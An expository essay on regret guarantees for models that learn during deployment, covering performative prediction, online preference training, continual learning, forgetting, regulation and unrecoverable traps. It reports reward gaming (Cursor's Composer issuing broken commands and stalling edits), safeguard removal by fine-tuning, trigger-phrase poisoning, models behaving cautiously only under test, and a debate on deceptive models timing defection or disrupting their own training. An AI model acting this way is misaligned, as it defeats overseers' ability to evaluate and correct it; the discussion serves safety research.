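The Q-learning method of Jin and colleagues can change its policy after every episode. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a learner that matches that method's regret bound, up to logarithmic factors, with far fewer policy changes. The learner keeps two sets of value estimates. It updates one set after every episode but chooses actions using the other, which it refreshes only at certain points. For episodes of ten steps, it refreshes its estimate for an action in a given state after each of the first 1,000 or so trials, and after that only when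 the number of trials has grown by another 0.45%. A million trials lead to about 2,500 refreshes. The total number of policy changes grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

These changes happen when the trial counts reach certain values, and a developer can't always have a new policy ready at that moment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, therefore fix the amount of data per deployment in advance and ask how many deployments the learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. They study problems in which $d$ features determine the rewards and the chances of moving between states. If every deployed policy is deterministic, the learner needs a number of deployments proportional to $dH$ in the worst case, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Deploying random mixtures of policies reduces this to a number roughly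 proportional to $H$. The paper's algorithms match both limits, apart from logarithmic factors in the second.

Collecting more data per release does not remove the dependence on $H$ unless the amount is exponentially large. A learner that plays the arcade game Breakout badly never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone, so it can't learn what to do there. Each deployment extends its knowledge by only a few steps, and the next policy has to start where that knowledge ends. In the worst case, an agent whose tasks become ten times as long needs roughly ten times as many releases.

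### When a release changes the next data

Regret does not account for how a different model might have changed the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that influence what they predict. One of its examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Perdomo and colleagues analyse a simple version of the feedback loop with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe a bank that predicts loan defaults. Suppose that 60% of high-risk applicants would default if the bank's prediction had no effect, and that every percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the default rate. The first model predicts 60%. Once the bank uses it, 63% default, so the retrained model predicts 63%, and then 63.9% default. With further retraining, the predictions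 settle at about 64.3%, where the predicted and actual rates agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

A stable model does not always have the lowest loss. Suppose that low-risk applicants are the mirror image, with a default rate of 40% before predictions have any effect. Predicting 75% for the high-risk group and 25% for the low-risk group then gives the lowest average squared error. The actual rates become 67.5% and 32.5%, so these predictions are less accurate as probabilities than the stable model's. Their average squared error is still lower (0.225 compared with 0.230) because they push the two groups further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A developer who minimised this loss directly would reward the model for changing people's outcomes to fit its predictions.

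Retraining settles on a stable model if four conditions hold. The loss must be strongly convex with some constant $\gamma$. Its gradient must change by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data. Changing the model's parameters by one unit must move the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far probability must shift to turn one distribution into the other. Finally, $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ must be less than 1. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the bank example, each retraining multiplies the distance by 0.3, so five retrainings leave 0.24% of the original distance. With a factor of 0.9, reducing the distance to 1% of the original takes 44 releases. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

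The third condition fails whenever people act on a threshold. Suppose doctors treat a type of patient if the predicted risk of illness is at least 50%, and the true risk is 60% without treatment and 20% with it. If the model predicts 60%, doctors treat these patients, and the next data show a risk of 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, the doctors stop treating, and the risk returns to 60%. No prediction is stable, and a developer who retrains only on the latest data will alternate between predicting 60% and 20% indefinitely.

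Retraining on all the data so far works better because the model then predicts the average of all past rates, as in the guessing game that introduced regret, and this average approaches 50%. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that reusing data from earlier releases makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results for language models retrained partly on the output of earlier models. These results are consistent with earlier findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise this kind of retraining.

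*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the successive models come from any no-regret learner, a random mixture of them is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture produces. As with DAgger, the regret bound covers whatever data the models give rise to, so the proof requires no assumption about how people respond.

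But a stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. In the medical example, the averaging model ends up recommending treatment in one release out of four, and the average risk stays at 50%. Treating everyone would reduce it to 20%.

Reaching a stable mixture can also take many releases. If average regret after $m$ releases is $1/\sqrt m$, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 10,000 releases. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to about $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for convex losses, where $d$ is now the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the accuracy. For ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 46, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a network with a billion parameters, it is several billion, far more than the 10,000 the older method would need.

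In practice, data change both because of the model and for outside reasons. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend the theory to this case. They replace the fixed stable model with one that changes as the world does, and work out when repeated retraining can track it.

### Training on preferences in rounds

Developers often improve a language model by alternating between collecting people's preferences and updating the model. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, analyses the regret of this loop. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt and someone picks the best. The developer fits a reward function $R$ to all the choices so far. The next model then gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

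$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\eta$ sets how strongly the estimated rewards change it. This is a form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). With pairs of answers, Kang shows that an online version of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward function, produces exactly the same models.

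Earlier work used a measure of regret that also penalises a model for departing from $\pi_0$, and showed that regret in this loop grows like $\ln T$. Kang instead considers only the answer with the highest estimated reward and compares it with the answer that is actually best. On this measure, total regret stays below a constant, however long the loop runs. The logarithmic growth in the earlier measure comes from the randomness that the formula is designed to keep in the model.

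That randomness also makes the result possible. Because rewards are bounded, every answer keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original probability, so comparisons that could expose a mistake keep occurring. The probability that the fitted rewards still rank a wrong answer first falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

Kang assumes that prompts are i.i.d., that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the best answer to each prompt beats every other by at least a fixed margin. The developer must also refit the rewards after every prompt, far more often than anyone releases a model. If the developer waits for a million prompts, the original model answers all of them without any benefit from learning.

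The constant in the bound can be very large. For pairs of answers and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound grows in proportion to $e^{8\eta}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 multiplies it by about nine million. In Kang's simulation, regret was close to zero well before round 100 for $\eta=1$, 2 and 3, which is much better than the bound. But the simulation had only six possible answers, and one answer in each pair came from the original model, which provides more exploration than the loop in the theorem.

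The constant bound applies to the model a developer would get by switching off the randomness and always giving the top-ranked answer. Under Kang's assumptions, the developer could eventually freeze that model with no further loss. The bound doesn't apply to the randomised answers that users in the loop receive.

### How far real release cycles fit

The bound for a changing world is weaker when releases are less frequent. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The table shows $1/\sqrt m$ for several schedules, as a percentage of the stakes.

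| Releases per year | Average regret after 1 year | Average regret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 16% |
| 6 | 41% | 13% |
| 36 | 17% | 5% |
| 365 | 5% | 2% |

A developer that releases a new language model every two months is in the second row and needs almost 17 years to reach 10%. Even a minor update counts as a release if it incorporates what happened in use. A major release trained only on other data doesn't count, though it may still be a much better model because it is larger or had better training. The regret bound doesn't explain that improvement and can't guarantee that it will continue.

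Some developers retrain a language model on data that the deployed model helped shape. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes these self-evolving systems. They need not learn from every interaction, because Christiano's argument about checking a random fraction of decisions also applies to them.

Missing data do more harm when they are not missing at random. Suppose that 30% of decisions are for business customers whose contracts forbid training on their data. Retraining can achieve low regret on the other 70% and still choose a model that fails for these customers every time. The upper bound on average regret rises by up to 0.3 of the stakes, and further releases do not reduce this increase.

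Even with complete data, the first model runs for a whole period before anyone can correct it, and it may lose $\rho k$ in that time. With stakes of $1 per decision and a million decisions between releases, that loss is $1 million. If one decision can cost $1 million, a single mistake can lose as much, and retraining comes too late to prevent it.

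## Models whose weights keep changing in use

A developer who retrains a model every few hours comes close to the online protocol. Continual learning would follow it fully by letting the model's weights keep changing from experience after release. Regret bounds require the learner to keep updating, and continual learning would meet that condition, which frozen models break. But neural networks may not meet the bounds' other conditions.

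### Products and research systems

The clearest deployed examples come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). In a simplified version of the training reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of acceptance, showing it scores $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$ on average, so the model should show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

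Training makes the actions that earned high rewards more probable. The calculation is valid only for actions that the current weights produced, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new weights and collect fresh data. In September 2025, that cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$) and rejected fewer.

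*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor tests each new version before release and can release one as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each version still stays frozen for a few hours, so this is very fast retraining. At that pace, the square-root rate for release periods falls to 2.4% of the stakes within a year if the training method has low regret.

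Most other systems that change their weights in use are research projects. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights using the input it is processing. Lee, McLeish and colleagues study a related method for long tasks in *Language Models Need Sleep*. The model periodically makes several passes over its recent context, stores the result in a set of fast-changing weights, and clears the context.

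SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model write its own training data. The model could answer 33.5% of questions about a passage from memory after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on text it had written about the passage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on an open model that edited its weights directly. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the model withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

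Google Research has a design meant to make changes to a model's weights accumulate. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In its prototype, Hope, some blocks of memory update quickly and others slowly. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), which shares its title with the paper by Lee and colleagues, adds a way to move knowledge from the fast blocks to the slow ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, training copies recent knowledge into previously unused parameters while the model is offline, and resets the temporary ones. The model then generates practice examples that mix different subjects, and trains on those that pass a filter. When the article was published, Google had published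 the method but not put it into a product.

Frontier developers disagree about whether they need continual learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2025 that it might be easier than it looked, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports. In February 2026 he told Ross Douthat that deployed agents still had fixed weights, that he doubted continual learning was necessary, and that doing without it might be one way to keep AI systems safe. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* summarises an interview in which Dubois discusses why it remains one of the field's biggest unsolved problems. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case for managing without it: new employees often take six months to become useful, and a long enough context window might hold that much experience. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026,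 *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described agents as still depending on text files for what they learn on the job.

### Regret when the best answer changes

An ordinary regret guarantee is the wrong guarantee even for a model whose weights keep changing. As in the earlier example, a copy of Hedge that never stops updating can meet that guarantee and still be wrong for 1,000 rounds in a row after the better option changes from A to B.

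Adaptive regret, which Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri introduced in 2007, rules this out by taking the worst interval:

$$\max_{1\le r\le s\le T}\left[\sum_{t=r}^{s}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\sum_{t=r}^{s}\ell_t(u)\right].$$

On every interval, a learner with low adaptive regret does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy for that interval, so good performance in one period cannot make up for poor performance in another.

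Fixed Share, an algorithm that Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, achieves this with a small change to Hedge. After each update, it takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the $N$ experts. No expert's weight can then fall below $\alpha/N$, however bad its record. The proof is the one for Hedge, started at the first round of the interval. The best expert for the interval begins with a weight of at least $\alpha/N$ and gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight each round. Regret over any $n$ consecutive rounds is therefore at most

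$$\frac1\eta\left[\ln\frac N\alpha+(n-1)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\right]+\frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

With two options, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\eta=0.26$, this bound is about 66 for every interval of up to 1,000 rounds. In the example, Fixed Share loses about 24 in the 1,000 rounds after the change, mostly in the first 25 rounds. More recent algorithms don't need to know the interval's length in advance, and their regret on every interval of $n$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{n\ln T}$.

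Dynamic regret instead follows the whole sequence and lets the comparison strategy change along the way:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t).$$

No learner can keep this low if the comparison strategy may change in every round. On a series of coin flips, a strategy that changes freely is always right, while any learner is wrong half of the time. A bound therefore has to depend on how much the comparison strategy changes. If it changes at most $S$ times, Fixed Share with a well-chosen learning rate has dynamic regret of at most

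$$\sqrt{\frac T2\left[\ln N+S\ln\frac N\alpha+(T-S-1)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\right]}.$$

For two options and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 629 with nine changes and 1,767 with 99, if $\alpha$ is close to $S/T$. Hedge's limit of 59 applies only when there are no changes. A model whose users' needs change every hundred decisions can therefore be wrong 18 percentage points more often than an ideal strategy and still satisfy the theorem.

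A neural network has no separate weight for each strategy it might follow, so it cannot run Fixed Share directly. The nearest equivalent is gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ that never shrinks. Suppose that no two permitted settings of the parameters are more than a distance $D$ apart, and that the slope of the loss is at most $G$. If $g_t$ is the gradient in round $t$, the step changes the squared distance from the parameters $x_t$ to any fixed setting $u$ by at most

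$$-2\eta\,g_t^\top(x_t-u)+\eta^2G^2.$$

For a convex loss, $g_t^\top(x_t-u)$ is at least the round's regret against $u$. A round with large regret therefore moves the parameters closer to $u$, which can't continue for long because the distance can't fall below zero. Summed over $n$ rounds, the total regret is at most $D^2/(2\eta)+\eta G^2n/2$, or $DG\sqrt n$ with the best step size.

The proof's only condition on the parameters at the start of the interval is that they are within $D$ of $u$, so a learner that has trained for years has the same guarantee as one that has just started.

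### Whether the bound extends to neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex, so the gradient may not point towards better weights. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every example, its gradient is zero and gradient descent stops changing its incoming weights, even if other weights would make the unit useful. Those weights then don't move towards $u$ even when regret is large, so the proof fails.

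Christiano nevertheless thinks that networks behave roughly as if the bound held. In the 2018 discussion below Zhu's FAQ, he wrote that the evidence so far was consistent with this. In 2021 he said the missing proof didn't worry him much, because if gradient descent can't find a good model, that limits an unaligned system as much as an aligned one. On this view, the relevant regret is measured against the best model that training can find. He said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted his view.

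Kosoy made a stronger claim about reinforcement learning in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. She wrote that any reasonable reinforcement learner must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. A prior is a probability distribution over possible environments, and Bayesian regret is the learner's expected regret when the environment is drawn from that prior. She thinks deep reinforcement learning meets this standard, although nobody can yet describe the prior or say how fast the regret vanishes. As a first lead on these questions, she cited work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues on what three-layer networks can learn from a fixed dataset.

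Kosoy's claim depends heavily on what counts as a "natural" prior, because some suitable prior exists even for a program that learns nothing. For example, a program that always picks A has no Bayesian regret under a prior in which A is always best. Until someone describes the prior, a developer can't get a reliable number from her claim or check whether the environment in use is likely under that prior. Christiano's claim is easier to test, because researchers can train a network on one task after another and see whether it keeps up with a model that training can find.

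### Loss of plasticity

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two classes of photograph apart, with 600 training images per class. They reset the output layer before each new task but carried over the other weights. After each task, they measured the network's accuracy on new images from the same two classes. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model.

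Forgetting cannot explain this result, because every test was on the task the network had just learned. The network had become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, five more at each stage, and kept access to all the earlier images. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but by the last stage it was about 5% less accurate.

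Many of the units in such networks had stopped responding, and the rest had become less varied. To fix this, Dohare and colleagues used continual backpropagation, which tracks how much each unit contributes to the layers above and regularly replaces a small fraction of the least useful ones. The new units have random incoming weights, but their outgoing weights start at zero so that a replacement does not disturb the network's current answers. The network then stayed able to learn throughout the series.

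These experiments count against the adaptive version of Christiano's claim, at least for standard training. A fresh network is by construction a model that training can find, and the old network fell further behind it as the tasks went on. The convex bound would have given both the same guarantee at the start of each task. The evidence is less clear for ordinary regret, whose comparison strategy must be one fixed network for the whole series, and perhaps no single network does well on all 2,000 tasks. (Dohare and colleagues also measured accuracy at the end of each task, so their figures leave out losses during learning, which regret would count.)

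The networks were small, and language models may be less affected. Clare Lyle and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that combining layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was highly effective at keeping networks trainable. Developers of language models already use similar methods. However, Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) reported a related problem in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After instruction tuning, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse than a version trained on 2.3 trillion. A single drop of this size would be tolerable, but a model that learned in use for years would train far longer and might lose more.

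### Forgetting

A network can also learn the new task well but lose its ability to do the old ones. Transformer explains that researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that it still occurs in large language models. A network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so changing them to learn something new can damage what they already store.

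In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then tested it on unrelated questions that it could answer before. When training could change all the weights, the score on the old questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71%. Lin and colleagues also gave the model a large memory layer and changed only the entries that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

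IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three strategies. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Regularisation makes important weights harder to change, and other methods add capacity for new skills. The best-known regularisation method is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

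$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\lambda$ limits both how much the model forgets and how much it learns.

Google's sleep method combines replay with added capacity. Search Engine Journal reports that when a model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier languages hardly dropped, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot them. This is promising, but the test covered only a short, planned series of languages, and nobody tried to disrupt the training. Zweiger and colleagues found that SEAL still forgot earlier passages as its edits accumulated. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said Google's results for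 Hope did not resolve the problem either.

How much forgetting matters for regret depends on how often old tasks return. If they never return, forgetting them adds no regret. If each task lasts for 1,000 rounds, a learner with Fixed Share's guarantee can relearn it each time with regret of at most 66. But a public chatbot's subject may change with every question, from law to medicine to cooking. Over an interval of only 50 rounds, a regret limit of 66 allows the learner to be wrong every time. Such a chatbot needs low regret against a single strategy that handles all the subjects, so it has to remember them.

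The theory of experts has its own version of replay. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) describes a learner that mixes some of its earlier weights into its current ones. An expert that once did well then keeps more weight than one that never did, so the learner incurs less extra loss when it returns to one of a few previously good experts than when it has to find a new one among a million.

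### Why developers freeze their models

Freezing lets a developer test the same model that people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show what would be lost without it. Evaluators check that CodeBot refuses to write malware, and the developer releases it. If its weights then change with every accepted or rejected suggestion, the evaluators' report gradually stops describing the model in use. Continuous testing may not solve this, because the model also learns from the tests, and it might learn to behave cautiously only when a conversation resembles a test.

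CodeBot might also learn to refuse less. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction would gradually comply more often. If 990 of every 1,000 people who object were security professionals and ten were criminals, all 1,000 would be happier when the model complied. None of their feedback would favor refusing, so a no-regret learner would learn to comply with everyone.

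CodeBot is hypothetical, but Cursor had a milder form of the problem. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool command. In the simplest form of this training, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, which is better than the negative reward for a failed task. So Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

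Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with on real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done. This is plausible for an edit that a programmer sees within the hour, but less reassuring for harm that falls on someone other than the user or appears months later.

Safety training is also easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by training it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. The likely reason, according to the Oxford article, is that a model's refusals and its other abilities depend on the same weights.

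Attackers can also falsify the feedback that a learner receives. A regret bound holds even when an opponent chooses the losses, but it covers only the losses reported to the learner. If attackers falsify the feedback in $C$ rounds, regret on the true losses can exceed the bound by up to $2C$, because each false report can change both the learner's loss and the comparison strategy's loss by 1. With 50 false reports in 1,000 rounds, Hedge's bound rises from 19 to 119.

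Attackers can do more damage by concentrating on a rare situation, where the damage would barely change an average. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) made language models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase by adding 250 documents to their training data. That was enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They studied pretraining, but a product that trained on its users' conversations would let anyone with an account supply the documents.

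One proposal in the Oxford article is to limit how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested. This conflicts with the purpose of letting the model learn. Suppose the limit is a total variation distance of 0.05 for the answers to any prompt, and the tested model always chooses A. If only B is right for the next 1,000 rounds, the updated model can choose B with a probability of at most 5%, so on average it is wrong in at least 950 of them. The same limit is also too loose for safety. If the tested model gave dangerous answers to 0.1% of requests, an updated model within the limit could give them to 5.1%.

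A limit that applied only to dangerous behaviour would avoid the conflict. The Oxford article suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, or checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after each update. It acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

Customers have a simpler reason to prefer a frozen model. IBM quotes Goodhart as saying that trust in modern AI depends on static weights, because people expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. A model that learned separately from each user could also behave differently for each one, making its faults harder to reproduce.

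### Rules for systems that learn after release

The EU AI Act allows continual learning but sets conditions on it for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, a kind of feedback loop studied in research on performative prediction. A high-risk system also has to pass a conformity assessment before release, and a substantial modification normally requires another one. But under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment.

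The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted a similar rule for medical devices. It had mostly authorised "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. In 2022, Congress allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer uses this plan to describe the intended modifications, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application. The plan may include updates that the software makes automatically.

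Both rules suit a small online learner around a frozen model. A manufacturer could describe in advance a component that adjusts one threshold within a stated range, and test the device at both ends of that range. Describing what a language model might learn from millions of conversations would be much harder. A worst-case regret bound is most useful when nobody can predict how the data will change, but under these rules the developer has to predict how the model will change in response.

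## Mistakes that later learning cannot repair

Even a model that learned immediately from every decision could make a mistake so harmful that nothing it learned afterwards would make up for it. An ordinary regret bound does not rule this out.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does. In the other environment, the roles of $a$ and $b$ are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

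Suppose the learner's policy takes $b$ in the first round with probability $p$. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is at least about $10{,}000p$ where $a$ is safe and $10{,}000(1-p)$ where $b$ is safe. At least one of these figures is 5,000 or more, so no policy has low regret in both environments. No learner can avoid this, because the only way to find out which action is the trap is to take one. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the same problem as a choice between Heaven and Hell. The paper also says that learning theory has no good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps, although "the real world is full of traps, most notably death".

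The kind of regret that Hedge keeps low would not measure this mistake. It compares the learner with fixed options on the same sequence of losses, and once the agent is in the trap, both actions lose 1 in every round, so the agent has no regret from then on. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in Hell counts as a success under guarantees of this type. Regret includes the harm from a trap only if it compares the agent with a policy that would have stayed out of it.

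Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, as in Christiano's low-stakes condition, or that the environment resets after each episode. Algorithms designed under these assumptions can be dangerous when the assumptions fail, because they explore. If an agent picks one of ten actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the ten is a trap, it has a 63% chance of entering the trap within 1,000 rounds and a 99% chance within 5,000. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

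### Errors hidden by a good average

A low total loss can also hide serious harm. Christiano describes a malicious predictor that offsets wrong answers to important questions by doing well on trivial details. Suppose it makes 10,000 predictions, of which 100 are important. On each trivial prediction it loses 0.02 less than the best human, and on each important one it loses 1 more. Its total loss is then 98 lower than the human's, even though it got every important prediction wrong.

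Christiano's proposed fix is to add a strategy to the comparison class: using human judgement for the important questions and the predictor for the rest. That strategy finishes 100 ahead of the predictor, so the predictor now has a regret of 100.

This limits the number of important errors but does not prevent them. Hedge's regret limit for two options over 10,000 rounds is 59, so a predictor that met this limit against that strategy could still get 59 of the 100 important questions wrong. Counting each important error as a loss of 1,000 would not help, because the limit grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. It would rise to 59,000 and still permit 59 such errors. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano calls the predictor's behaviour very unnatural and thinks it shouldn't be necessary to design around it. But a regret bound does not rule that behaviour out, and a limit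 of 59 important errors gives no protection if the first one is fatal.

### Whether learning in use prevents a first failure

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that online learning hardly changes this risk. At step $t$, an online learner uses a model that has learned from steps 1 to $t-1$. A model trained on those same steps and then released would be the same model and make the same decision. Online learning is therefore no better at removing a hidden fault than ordinary training of the same length. Hubinger considers online learning more dangerous because ordinary training usually takes place in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world, and online learning does not.

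The proof of online-to-batch conversion relied on the same fact. But an online learner is equivalent to a frozen model only for one step at a time. Over many steps, a learner that keeps updating can stop repeating a mistake, which a frozen model can't do. Hubinger answers that a catastrophe is by definition something nobody can recover from. Developers can always try to correct a model after it misbehaves, whether or not it learns online, so the danger is that it does something so bad that correction comes too late. He thinks avoiding such acts requires a worst-case guarantee.

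The person he was answering was mainly worried about deceptive models, which behave well during training but would defect, or turn against their developers, given a good opportunity. This person agreed that online learning would not make such a model less likely to arise, but thought it might make one less likely to defect, because a model whose weights change right after a bad act faces a quicker and more obvious threat than one that people might eventually shut down. This person was also more pessimistic about worst-case guarantees and wanted researchers to do more to estimate probabilities.

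Hubinger accepted that online learning might make it harder for a deceptive model to defect, but he was not sure that this was good. An early defection warns people while the damage is recoverable, and they lose that warning if the threat of correction makes the model wait. He expected such a model to defect eventually, even if it had to risk choosing the wrong time. He thought that worst-case guarantees were achievable with a form of adversarial training that uses tools for inspecting a model's internals. He had also estimated probabilities for i.i.d. situations, but considered these extremely hard to create in practice. A model may go from situations where it can't benefit from defecting to ones where it can, and its earlier behaviour is then poor evidence of what it will do.

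Another participant pointed out that the model would not need to cause a global catastrophe at step $t$, because disrupting its own training would be enough. Regret bounds assume that every update takes place, so a model that can interfere with its updates can end the guarantee without breaking any limit that applied up to that point.

Hubinger's argument is convincing for a single unrecoverable act. The reply is stronger for failures that begin small, provided that somebody notices them.

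### Delegating to an adviser

An agent can learn about a trap without entering it if it can ask someone who already knows. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser, who then acts in its place while the agent observes the action. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action, but otherwise its choices can be poor.

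The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers possible gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the same state. If so, the action can't be a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser.

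In the two-environment example, the adviser always takes the safe action, which is $a$ in one environment and $b$ in the other. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates its first decision. If the adviser takes $a$, the agent discards the hypothesis that $a$ is a trap and never has to delegate again.

Kosoy's bound gives less weight to later rewards, so only about the next $h$ rounds matter. Average regret falls like $h^{-1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows like $h^{1/4}$, except with a small probability that also shrinks as $h$ grows. Ignoring constants, 100 million rounds would give an average regret of 1% and 100 delegations. But the constants are large. The constant for regret grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses it is over 1,000, so the bound is uninformative until $h$ exceeds a trillion. The proof also requires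 the true hypothesis to be one of the $N$.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

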